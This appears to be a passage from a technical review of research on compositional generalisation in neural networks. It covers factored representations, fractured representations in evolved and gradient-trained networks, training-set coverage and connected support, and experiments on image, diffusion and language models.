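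Uselis and colleagues also tried the method on networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. They solved for the vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best network classified at least one factor with more than 90 per cent accuracy. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, did best on colours. DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from images alone, did best on shape, size and orientation. No network came close to a perfect score on every factor, which an exactly factored code would allow.

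### What success on every combination would require

The 2025 theorem starts from a factored code and derives generalisation. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, from successful generalisation to the form of the code. They consider an encoder, which turns an image into a code, followed by a linear readout. For each value of a factor, the readout computes a weighted sum of the code, then picks the value with the highest sum. Training changes only the readout.

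They set three requirements, which apply to a whole family of permitted training sets:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is a region of the code space that the readout assigns to it.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set, the readout names every factor correctly on all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

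Transferability already implies divisibility, but the group lists divisibility separately because it determines how many dimensions a code needs.

The main theorem covers k factors with two values each, which gives 2^k combinations. The family of permitted training sets can contain either every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or every set made up of one anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. For ten factors, this means training on 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations. In either case, if the readout learns by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss and meets all three requirements, the code must be linearly factored. The directions for different factors must also be orthogonal (at right angles), as (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are in the table above.

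The proof uses a known result about linear classifiers. If a classifier can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent gradually turns its boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them. In that position, the boundary cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half at a right angle.

Suppose a readout learns to name shapes from a red square, a red circle and a blue square. The red circle is the only circle, so it must be one of the examples nearest to the boundary. In other permitted training sets, the blue circle is the only circle, or one of the squares is the only square. Stability requires all these training sets to give the same boundary, so all four objects must lie at the same distance from it, with squares on one side and circles on the other.

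So changing the colour can only move an object parallel to the shape boundary. The proof then shows that the shortest line from a lone example to the other class ends at the object that differs from it only in shape. This line is perpendicular to the boundary and has the same length for red and blue objects, so changing the shape always adds the same vector, which makes the code linearly factored. Colour changes are orthogonal to shape changes because they run parallel to the boundary.

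The converse also holds when each factor has two values. If the representation is linearly factored with orthogonal directions, ordinary training on any permitted set produces a readout that is correct on every combination.

A readout trained on a linearly factored representation can still fail on new combinations if the directions for different factors are not at right angles. Take the codes (0, 0) for a red square, (2, 0) for a red circle, (−3, 1) for a blue square and (−1, 1) for a blue circle. They are linearly factored, since changing the shape from square to circle always adds (2, 0) and changing the colour from red to blue always adds (−3, 1). But when gradient descent trains a linear readout of shape on the first three objects, the boundary settles halfway between the red square and the red circle, where the first number is 1. The blue circle's first number is −1, so the readout classifies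 it as a square. A different linear readout would classify all four correctly, but this training does not find it. The 2025 theorem does not rule out this failure, because it guarantees only that someone can build a good classifier from the recovered vectors.

### How many dimensions a code needs

If linear readouts must identify k factors, divisibility alone requires a code of at least k numbers, however many values each factor has. For example, three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, and each factor needs one straight boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two numbers per code are too few. Three numbers, one per factor, are enough.

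This minimum requires the values of each factor to lie along a line, like sizes from small to large. If the readout must instead give the same high score to every correct value and the same low score to every wrong one, the minimum for n values per factor rises to 1 + k(n − 1). For ten factors with ten values each, the two minimums are 10 and 91. When Uselis and colleagues trained codes on artificial data with the usual cross-entropy loss, the codes needed little more than the smaller minimum.

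### How close real networks come

The same 2026 paper measures how far this structure exists in more than two dozen pretrained encoders, including versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a Google model that, like CLIP, learns from images and captions). The test images came from three collections, one of simple shapes, one of photographs of real objects, and one of computer-rendered animals in different surroundings. Each collection contains every combination of its factors exactly once.

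For each factor value, the researchers averaged the codes of all the images with that value. They then tried to reconstruct each image's code by adding the averages for its factor values. Their score, R², is the share of the variation between codes that these sums reproduce, so a perfectly factored code scores 1. They scored only the directions that linear classifiers use to identify factor values, and first rescaled the codes so that no single direction could dominate. An artificial code with no information about one of its two factors scored 0.991 without this rescaling and 0.564 with it.

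The pretrained encoders scored between about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an encoder with random weights. The remainder comes from interactions between factors, such as a code for "large" that differs between squares and hearts. It can't come from differences between pictures of the same combination, because each combination has only one image.

The directions for different factors were close to orthogonal. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same or opposite directions. Within a factor, it was about 0.54. In the untrained encoder, the average for different factors was 0.32. This comparison is more informative than the low cosines alone, because codes with hundreds of dimensions have room for many nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, for example, have an average absolute cosine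 of only about 0.03.

To relate the scores to generalisation, the group trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three collections, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, though it flattened where accuracy was nearly perfect. It also held when the group used CLIP-style captions as classifiers on images with unusual adjective-noun pairs, which the encoders were unlikely to have seen in training.

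This is a correlation across encoders that also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve both numbers. The two numbers are also not entirely separate, because R² covers only the directions that the classifiers use, so a poor set of classifiers could lower both.

The measurements also showed that many factors took up fewer dimensions than the 2025 theorem assumes. In one CLIP-type model, the six sizes of the simple shapes lay almost on a single line, so their vectors were far from independent. Uselis and colleagues anticipated this problem and expect a weaker assumption to be enough.

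### How much the theorem rules out

The 2026 theorem doesn't show that every network that answers correctly on new combinations has a linearly factored code. Uselis and colleagues construct codes from which linear readouts identify both factors perfectly, even though R² is as low as 0.32. A code only has to fall in the right region to give the right answer, and its position within that region doesn't affect accuracy.

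Stability rules out these cases, and the group describes it as an idealisation. They argue that without it, boundaries could run arbitrarily close to the data, and retraining on another permitted set could divide the code space quite differently. This is a good reason to want something like stability, but the theorem doesn't cover readouts that agree on every answer while giving slightly different probabilities. It seems plausible that approximate stability leads to an approximately factored code, but the group leaves that question to future work.

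The fixed encoder also departs from practice, since engineers usually train the encoder and the readout together on one dataset. A network that handles new combinations after this training generalises compositionally in the ordinary sense, even if its encoder would fail with readouts trained on other permitted sets. The restriction to two values per factor seems less serious, although the measurements in pretrained encoders rely on an extension to many values that the main theorem doesn't prove.

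The theorem also assumes a linear readout. If the last part of a network is nonlinear, the theorem can still apply to the code just before the final weighted sum, but it doesn't constrain the form of earlier layers. It also covers only tasks that require naming the factors. A linear readout of a linearly factored code adds up one contribution per factor, so it can't compute XOR, where the answer depends on whether two factors agree. A network that has to combine its factors in this way needs further nonlinear layers, or conjunction features in its code.

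A code that added one vector for each property would also have trouble with pictures of several objects, because a red square beside a blue circle would have the same code as a blue square beside a red circle. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", where the parts are the same but their roles differ. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of factor values doesn't capture which property belongs to which object.

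### A skull drawn by two networks

Akarsh Kumar and three colleagues took a more sceptical view in their 2025 position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They proposed that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite of a factored representation. By "representational optimism" they mean the belief that good internal representations develop by themselves as models and datasets grow.

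Their alternative is the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is entangled if, for example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background. The researchers compare such representations to software full of copied code and special cases. The ideal would be a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism per concept and keeps different concepts separate.

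The evidence comes mainly from networks that each draw a single picture, including the skull from the introduction. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network once for every pixel produces the picture. The researchers could also plot an internal neuron's output at every pixel to see what that neuron contributes, which let them inspect the whole computation step by step.

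The original skull evolved on Picbreeder, where users chose the parents of each new generation from 15 images at a time. The software made random changes to the weights and sometimes added neurons or connections. To make a fair comparison, the researchers rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network that performed the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost exactly.

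The networks' internal representations were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, so a single computation served both halves of the skull. Some neurons corresponded to the overall outline and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons showed patchy, irregular patterns, and the skull became symmetric only at the final output, after 12 layers.

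The effects of changing single weights fit these differences. Changing one weight opened the evolved skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, while changes to the gradient-trained network distorted its skull and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose representative examples that showed both networks at their best, and released the complete set. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images, with standard ReLU units, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The last check matters because changing one weight at a time could miss orderly changes that require several weights to change together.

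### What the skulls show about larger networks

The skull experiment is only weak evidence about compositional generalisation because it did not test the gradient-trained network on new combinations. The two factors are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the network saw every pixel of the picture in training, so it saw every combination of their values.

The weight changes also give the evolved network an advantage. Picbreeder altered weights and let people choose from the results, so networks whose pictures changed in interesting ways were more likely to produce descendants. Gradient descent on a fixed picture involves no such selection. The evolved network is better at the same kind of change that shaped its ancestors, but this advantage may not carry over to other kinds of generalisation.

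The researchers suspect that the order of learning made the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything that resembled a skull, and later features built on it. The network trained by gradient descent was trained to match the finished image from the start. Woolley and Stanley (2011) provide some support for this explanation. They used the same evolutionary software to reproduce given Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way, and the resulting networks were larger and more convoluted than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* therefore leaves open whether other ways of using gradient descent would avoid the problem.

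For large models, the researchers rely partly on mistakes that seem to depend on context. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a sequence but failed when the sequence consisted of words. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These failures fit the hypothesis, but each text example rests on three attempts with a model that is now old. The failures could also come from a single mechanism that works less well on unusual inputs.

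Success is just as ambiguous as failure. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but the researchers point out that it might have learned either one general method or more special cases. If both success and failure are compatible with fractured representations, behavioural tests can't settle the question, and the evidence has to come from examining the models' internals.

Some of that evidence does favour the hypothesis. A transformer trained only on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the state of the board. Later analysis found that it updated this representation through many narrow rules, some applying only to particular squares. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

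The Othello example also shows why the skull results don't directly contradict the measurements in CLIP and DINO. Uselis and colleagues measured the codes that networks produce for different inputs, while the researchers in the skull experiment examined the weights and the steps that lead to the output. A network can produce an orderly code through a disorderly computation. The theorem about linear readouts doesn't restrict how the encoder works, so even a perfect R² would not rule out fracture in earlier layers.

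*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* also suggests that fracture could hamper continual learning, in which a network keeps acquiring new skills. If a network has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned for one doesn't carry over to the other. This would be a practical problem, but a different one from failing on new combinations.

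Whether the skull result extends to large models depends largely on what happens when one network has to learn many related things. A network that draws one skull gains nothing in training from representing symmetry only once, but one that has to draw millions of different skulls might. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* proposes testing this with two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, and leaves open whether the representation would become unified or accumulate more special cases. In 2025 training experiments by Uselis and colleagues, linearly factored codes emerged as training covered more combinations, which gives some reason to expect a unified representation.

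## The view that ordinary networks compose when training covers enough combinations

If factored codes emerge once training covers enough combinations, compositional generalisation may need no special architecture or training method. Two 2025 papers tested this idea and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn to compose as data and model size grow, while Uselis and colleagues found that more data does little to help.

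### Tasks built from modules

Redhardt and colleagues define a compositional task family as a set of M modules and a rule that turns any selection of up to K modules into a task. A task here is any function from inputs to outputs. The modules could be, for example, objects a scene can contain or goals a robot can pursue.

The definition also requires that different selections produce different tasks, so every module affects the task. The length of the shortest program for the composition rule must also grow less than exponentially with K, which excludes families where every selection has its own unrelated task, like a language made entirely of idioms.

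The number of tasks grows quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32.

To produce many such tasks, the group used small neural networks. Each module is a table of weights, and selecting several modules adds their tables together. The task with input x then has the output

y = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x),

where Θₘ is the table for module m and zₘ is its strength, which is between 0.5 and 1 for selected modules and zero for the rest. All tasks share the final weights Ω. The group calls this task generator a hyperteacher. The weights of the modules add up, but the outputs do not, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero after the addition. A learner therefore can't solve a new task by solving its modules separately and adding the answers.

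The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next. It was trained to predict y from x and a description of the task. Training drew new inputs at every step, so the only limit on the training data was the number of different tasks.

### More tasks and larger networks

The group held out between 12.5 and 99 per cent of the tasks and scored the network on them using R², here the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions reproduce. R² rose with the number of training tasks, whether the researchers held out fewer tasks or enlarged the family with more modules or more modules per task. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger families required a smaller share of their tasks in training.

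Larger networks also did better when given enough training tasks, even though they have more room to memorise those tasks one by one. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons. The results were similar in a second task family, where the network chose moves in a grid world with several combined preferences.

The researchers also varied the task descriptions, using 16 modules in total and up to three in each task. Some descriptions listed the module strengths directly, while others scrambled them so that no weighted sum could recover them well.

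| Task description | Recovery of the modules from the description by a linear readout (R²) | Score on new tasks (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same list after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The list after a fixed, reversible neural network | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| The list with intervals of its values swapped | 0.73 | 0.98 |
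| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.97 |

All six descriptions led to good performance on new tasks, although the scrambled ones required larger networks. A linear readout could recover the modules from the third hidden layer with an R² of at least 0.90 in every case, so the networks had apparently learned to unscramble the descriptions. Scrambling reduced performance more in the grid world, where networks got 82 to 84 per cent of new tasks correct with scrambled descriptions, compared with 92 per cent with the others.

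### Why a general solution can be small

A network that stored every task separately would need room for a number of tasks that grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a multilayer perceptron can instead approximate every task of a hyperteacher, with an error of at most ε, using a number of neurons proportional to

1/√ε + M.

The proof builds such a network. Its first layer adds up the weights of the selected modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The network must then multiply these sums by the numbers in x. ReLU networks can't multiply exactly, but the identity

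ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

reduces multiplication to squaring, and a ReLU layer can approximate a square by joining short straight lines. The error shrinks with the square of each line's length, which is where the 1/√ε comes from. The number of multiplications depends on the size of x and of the task's hidden layer, but not on the number of modules.

This theorem shows that a compact general solution exists, but it doesn't show that training finds it. The researchers suggest that networks find it because gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, though they leave open when this is guaranteed. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem on whether training finds the solution.

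### Which combinations have to appear

The number of training combinations alone does not determine whether a network can generalise. Each of the three grids below contains five of the nine coloured shapes from the introduction.

In the first grid, green never appears in training, so no learner could know how to handle it.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | train |
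| Blue | train | train | – |
| Green | – | – | – |

Redhardt and colleagues say that a training set has compositional support if every module appears in it at least once. The second grid meets this condition, but in it green and triangles occur only together.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | – |
| Blue | train | train | – |
| Green | – | – | train |

A training set has connected support if one can get from any training combination to any other in steps that each keep at least one value the same. In the second grid, no such path leads to the green triangle. The third grid is connected, since one can go from red square to red circle to blue circle to blue triangle to green triangle.

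| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | – |
| Blue | – | train | train |
| Green | – | – | train |

A simple sum shows why connection matters. Each colour and each shape has a number, and the correct answer for an object is the sum of its two numbers. In the second grid, adding 10 to the numbers for red and blue and subtracting 10 from those for square and circle leaves all five training answers unchanged. But it raises the answer for a red triangle by 10 and lowers the answer for a green square by 10, so the training data do not determine either answer. In the third grid, any change that preserves the training answers must raise all colours and lower all shapes by the same amount, which leaves all nine answers unchanged.

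The group shows that the same problem arises for hyperteachers. If the support is disconnected, two different hyperteachers can produce identical training data, so no learner is guaranteed to find the right one. The theorem about recovering linearly factored codes from two combinations per value requires a chain of combinations for a similar reason.

The researchers then violated each condition in a family of tasks built from 16 modules, three per task. Networks did worse on new tasks when one module was missing from training, and also when the modules were split into two halves and no training task combined modules from both.

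They also tested two kinds of imbalance. When every training task contained at least one of a few popular modules, performance did not suffer. When a few unpopular modules each occurred in only one training task, it dropped noticeably, even though this training set had both compositional and connected support. The two conditions are therefore not sufficient. The group's explanation is that a network can memorise a handful of tasks with an unpopular module at little cost, so nothing pushes it to learn the module itself. The SCAN networks that learned "jump" only as a command on its own may have failed for the same reason. (*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines module coverage in transformers.)

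### Prompts for image generators

Redhardt and colleagues also looked for signs of composition in four downloadable image generators: FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 families of prompts, each with a fixed pattern and interchangeable parts. One family combines an animal, a food used as its eyes and a piece of clothing, such as a panda with melon eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, identified the parts in each picture, and a picture counted as a success if they all matched the prompt.

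The group also trained linear classifiers to identify the requested parts from the generators' internal activity, and tested them on combinations left out of the classifiers' training. They used activity from late layers because early layers contain the prompt almost directly. Generators succeeded more often on prompt families whose parts were easier to decode. Across the 27 families, how easily the parts could be decoded accounted for between 49 and 76 per cent of the variation in success, depending on the generator.

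This result fits the idea that successful composition goes with a simple internal code for the parts, but it is only a correlation. The families differ in difficulty, from coloured animals to pictures with exactly twenty tomatoes, and a difficult prompt could reduce both numbers. The result is also weak evidence about coverage, because the researchers did not control which combinations were in the generators' training data.

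### The same question with pictures

In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues controlled coverage exactly. They chose two factors, such as colour and shape, with n values each, which gives a grid of n² combinations, and included k combinations for each value in training. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. The training cells form diagonal bands that wrap around the edges of the grid, so every colour occurs with k shapes and every shape with k colours. Position, background and other properties vary freely within each cell. With eight positions and twelve orientations, the 8 cells contain 768 different images.

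Most experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, with one linear readout for each factor. The researchers gave it favourable conditions, such as choosing the best version from each training run by its accuracy on the held-out combinations, which a developer could not do in practice.

Even so, when training covered six of the nine cells in a three-by-three grid, the networks' accuracy was 27 to 95 per cent lower on unseen combinations than on new images of the training combinations, where it was nearly perfect. In every dataset, though, the drop was small for at least one factor, such as 3 per cent for orientation in one dataset and 17 per cent for object colour in another.

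For coloured digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The grid design may explain this, because each colour occurs in training with two of the three digits, and an unseen combination always pairs a colour with the third. A network that uses colour to predict the digit will tend to rule out the correct one.

Colour becomes a weaker shortcut as k grows. A predictor that uses only colour can predict the right shape in 1/k of the training images, which is all of them for k = 1 but only an eighth for k = 8. A pair store can still fit the training data for any k, but it needs n × k entries, so a bias towards short solutions should make storage less likely too as k grows.

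The experiments are consistent with this. On a ten-by-ten grid of coloured digits, with 60,000 training images each time, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0 per cent at k = 4 to 95.1 per cent at k = 8.

Increasing the number of values, n, also helped when k stayed the same, even though the share of combinations in training, k/n, fell. The entry count doesn't explain this, since the n × k entries of a pair store and the 2n entries of separate rules for colour and shape both grow in proportion to n. The finding does agree with the hyperteacher results, where larger families required a smaller share of their tasks in training.

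### Four times as many images

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of quantity alone by increasing the number of images without adding combinations. They went from 7,500 to 30,000 images for two datasets, and up to 120,000 for two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones.

This test used n = 3 and k = 1, so the training set was the diagonal of the grid, where each colour appeared with only one shape. Adding more images of the same combinations would not make it possible to distinguish the effect of colour from that of shape.

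The group then ran a more informative version of the test, using photographs of real objects and k = 2, which gives connected support. More photographs of the same combinations still did not help, but more values and more combinations per value did. Results from their largest grid of artificial shapes, with 14 values per factor and 13 combinations per value in training, give a similar hint. A transformer scored 66.0 per cent on the unseen combinations after training on 60,000 images and 57.3 per cent after training on 120,000.

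### Three phases of representation

The same group examined how the networks' internal representations changed with training coverage. They trained linear classifiers on images of all combinations to measure how well each factor could be decoded. They also measured how close each representation was to a sum of vectors, one for each factor value. The results fell into three phases.

| Share of combinations in training | Factors decodable | Linear structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
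|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | less than 80% correct | absent | chance |
| 25 to 75% | about 100% correct | beginning to emerge | 60 to 80% |
| More than 75% | about 100% correct | R² above 0.8, directions nearly orthogonal | above 90% in most datasets |

The group calls the features of the first phase spurious because they don't identify the factors reliably. In the second phase, the internal code identifies both factors, but the network's readouts still misclassify many new combinations. The code is close to linearly factored only in the third phase. These boundaries come from the paper's main text, but its summary starts the second phase at 10 per cent, without a gap.

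The percentages probably don't carry over to other grids. The coloured digits had ten values per factor and the artificial shapes had 14, so a share of 10 per cent or less can only mean k = 1, which is the diagonal. The end of the first phase may therefore depend on when the grid becomes connected rather than on a particular share. In another dataset, which has computer-rendered images of 60 animals against 60 backgrounds, 10 per cent would mean six backgrounds per animal.

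Coverage also mattered for networks pretrained on large image collections. The researchers froze these networks and trained only a small classifier on top. All of them did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still improved when the classifier trained on more combinations. On the artificial shapes, a nonlinear classifier on top of the largest DINO network scored 70 per cent on new combinations after training on a quarter of the grid, and 95 per cent after training on 93 per cent of it. For CLIP, the scores were 64 and 84 per cent.

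### Two meanings of "more data"

The two papers disagree mostly because they mean different things by scaling the data. Redhardt and colleagues added distinct training tasks, each of which already had an endless supply of examples, and this improved performance. Adding more images of combinations already in the training set, as Uselis and colleagues did, didn't help. Both groups found that performance improved with the number of distinct combinations.

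Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varied the number of training images and the number of combinations separately. They trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw one of four shapes in one of eight colours. The training sets contained 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and covered 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the 32 combinations. For a fixed number of images, covering more combinations improved results, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve results.

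The group then changed the number of shapes and colours while keeping the total near 15,000 images. The table shows the settings with the lowest coverage. A prediction for a held-out image counted as correct only if both the shape and the colour were right. The third column, calculated from the grid size, gives the minimum number of combinations needed to connect S shapes and C colours, which is S + C − 1.

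| Shapes × colours | Combinations in training | Minimum for connected support | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 (25%) | 11 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 (25%) | 15 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 (25%) | 19 | 59.1% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 (25%) | 23 | 100% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 (50%) | 11 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 (50%) | 15 | 100% |

In all other settings, with 50 or 75 per cent coverage, the models drew every held-out combination correctly. The first four rows have the same share of combinations in training but very different results, so the share alone predicts accuracy poorly. Sethi and colleagues found that the average number of training combinations per shape predicted it better. The total number of combinations predicted it about as well as that average, and twelve settings were too few to show which of the two was better.

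Connected support may explain much of the pattern. Two of the three poor results come from training sets that were too small to be connected. The third training set had only one combination more than the minimum, so a random selection may well have left it disconnected too. In a separate experiment, the group trained models on 11 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, just enough to connect the grid. With only about 3,400 images, they got 93.2 per cent of shapes and 94.5 per cent of colours right on held-out combinations. Shape and colour were scored separately, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 38.4 per cent for 8 combinations, but the difference is large.

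More coverage did not help with every pair of factors. At 75 per cent coverage, models asked to draw a given number of objects of a given shape got the shape right in only 10.0 per cent of held-out images and the number right in 46.4 per cent. In most of these images, objects touched and merged into one blob. The models also had trouble combining shape and size. The researchers suggest this is because a triangle and a circle with the same size setting cover different areas, so the two factors interact in the image itself.

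### How much coverage is enough

Robots that carry out several steps in a row face a version of the same problem. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which every instruction appeared at least once in training, but small training sets still led to poor results on new sequences. Success levelled off before training covered every sequence, at about 8 training sequences for tasks with 16 possible sequences and about 16 for tasks with 64.

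The second figure has a simple interpretation. If each of three steps has four options, there are 64 sequences, and 16 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of options for every two steps. According to the paper, covering pairs prevents an instruction for one step from becoming a clue to the others, but longer tasks may require covering larger groups of steps.

A larger dataset can also slow generalisation if it covers its combinations more thinly. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), small language models trained for the same number of steps on each of two datasets. They reached full accuracy on new combinations with the smaller, denser dataset, but with the larger, sparser one they began to generalise much later and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. The researchers expect that they would have reached it with more training, so this is evidence about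 the speed of learning more than about final accuracy.

### Questions about coloured blocks

*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studies visual question answering (VQA), in which a network answers questions about pictures. Its dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of blocks in two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. CLEVR-HOPE has 29 training sets, and each leaves out one combination of two properties, such as rubber cylinders, from both the pictures and the questions.

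Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mainly tested LXMERT, a transformer for pictures and text, on up to 560,000 picture-question pairs. They measured the systematicity gap, the difference in accuracy between questions about the held-out pair and questions about familiar pairs. More training data improved accuracy in general, but the average gap on questions of normal difficulty stopped shrinking at 5 to 6 percentage points.

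The gap depended on how many combinations the two kinds of property allow. It settled at 7 to 14 points for material and shape and for size and shape, which have six combinations each. It was close to zero for pairs that include colour, which have 16 or 24 combinations, even though each combination had fewer examples because the total number of examples stayed the same.

It is hard to know how much of this effect comes from variety. The researchers did not change the number of values, so the most varied pairs always involve colour, which may simply be easier to combine with other properties. They point out that the gaps followed the expected order even where raw accuracy did not, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. LXMERT also relies on an object detector trained separately beforehand, which may already have learned to recognise the properties. The number of training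 combinations also rose together with their share of the grid, because leaving out one of four combinations removes a quarter of the grid, while leaving out one of 24 removes about 4 per cent.

### Separating scale from coverage in a large model

Companies that build large models usually increase both kinds of data at once. A larger collection of web images contains more pictures of common combinations, such as red cars, but also a wider range of unusual ones. If the resulting model composes better, it isn't clear which increase caused the improvement.

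Even very large datasets leave out most combinations, as Uselis and colleagues showed by charting nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M. Some of these gaps are harmless, since few people will need a picture of a liquid bed, one of the combinations in their example grid. Other combinations may be missing only from the captions, because someone may photograph a tiny seat and call it a seat. The missing pairs probably don't split the vocabulary into unconnected groups, because common adjectives occur with many nouns. A more likely problem is that rare words appear in too few combinations, like the unpopular modules in the hyperteacher experiment.

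An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training large models on datasets that differ only in the number of distinct pairs and the number of images per pair. It could use 200 nouns and 200 adjectives, which form 40,000 pairs, and reserve 4,000 of these for testing.

| Training set | Distinct pairs | Images per pair | Total images | Images per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, few pairs | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million | 10,000 |
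| Small, many pairs | 20,000 | 100 | 2 million | 10,000 |
| Large, few pairs | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million | 100,000 |
| Large, many pairs | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 million | 100,000 |

All four sets would need connected support, with every word occurring equally often, and every model would need to train for the same number of steps. If coverage matters most, a model trained on the small set with many pairs should do better on the reserved pairs than one trained on the large set with few pairs, even though the small set has a tenth of the images. If the amount of data matters most, the model trained on the large set should do better. Repeating the comparison with models of several sizes would show whether a larger model can make up for missing combinations.

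Keeping the reserved pairs out of training would be the difficult part. Researchers would have to remove them from the pictures, the captions and any other data the model learns from. They would also need thousands of pictures of unusual pairs, and many of these would have to be artificial.

Language models are easier to test in this way, because researchers can write new combinations of functions at will. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports results for three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models, on tasks that required applying two functions in a row. A task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. With 100 training examples of these compositions, the models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights solved 17.0, 18.3 and 25.4 per cent of the tasks. With 250 examples, they solved 29.6, 33.6 and 36.6 per cent.

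The smallest model with 250 examples did better than the largest with 100, although it had an eighth of the weights. But additional examples can include new pairs of functions as well as provide more practice in composing. To separate these effects, the researchers could compare 250 examples drawn from a few pairs of functions with 250 drawn from many.

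## Whether factored inputs are enough

When a network that sees only pixels fails on a new combination, it is hard to tell whether it failed to separate the factors or failed to combine them. Researchers can rule out the first problem by supplying colour and shape as separate inputs, and then test how the rest of the network uses them.

### Mixed results from learned codes

Earlier tests used codes that networks had learned from images. In 2021, Montero and colleagues trained three types of VAE on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes and tested how well the models reconstructed combinations left out of training. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), the team found that disentangled codes were easier to interpret and helped networks learn some later tasks from fewer examples, but did not improve generalisation. The team assumed that such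 codes were necessary but not sufficient.

A 2022 study by Xu and colleagues, which held out combinations at random, had similar results. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) summarises both studies as finding either no relationship or a negative one between disentanglement and compositional generalisation. It also notes that both considered only VAEs that represent each factor with a single number. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear.

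Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) made the largest early comparison in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods on four image collections, one of which shows real objects attached to a robotic finger. The models had to predict the value of every factor, such as size or horizontal position. One test used combinations of values that never occurred together in training, although each value occurred in other combinations. Other tests used values missing from training altogether.

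Four of the methods first learned a disentangled code with little or no supervision. The researchers then froze the code and trained a small network to predict the factors from it. Disentanglement correlated with better results on the held-out images (0.63), but these four methods did worse overall than networks trained directly to predict the factors.

Schott and colleagues also replaced the learned code with a perfect one, made of the true factor values in a different order and with some signs reversed. The small network then predicted the factors of held-out images almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. This suggests that the earlier errors came from the learned codes. A method can separate the factors in images like those in training and still mix them up in images with new combinations.

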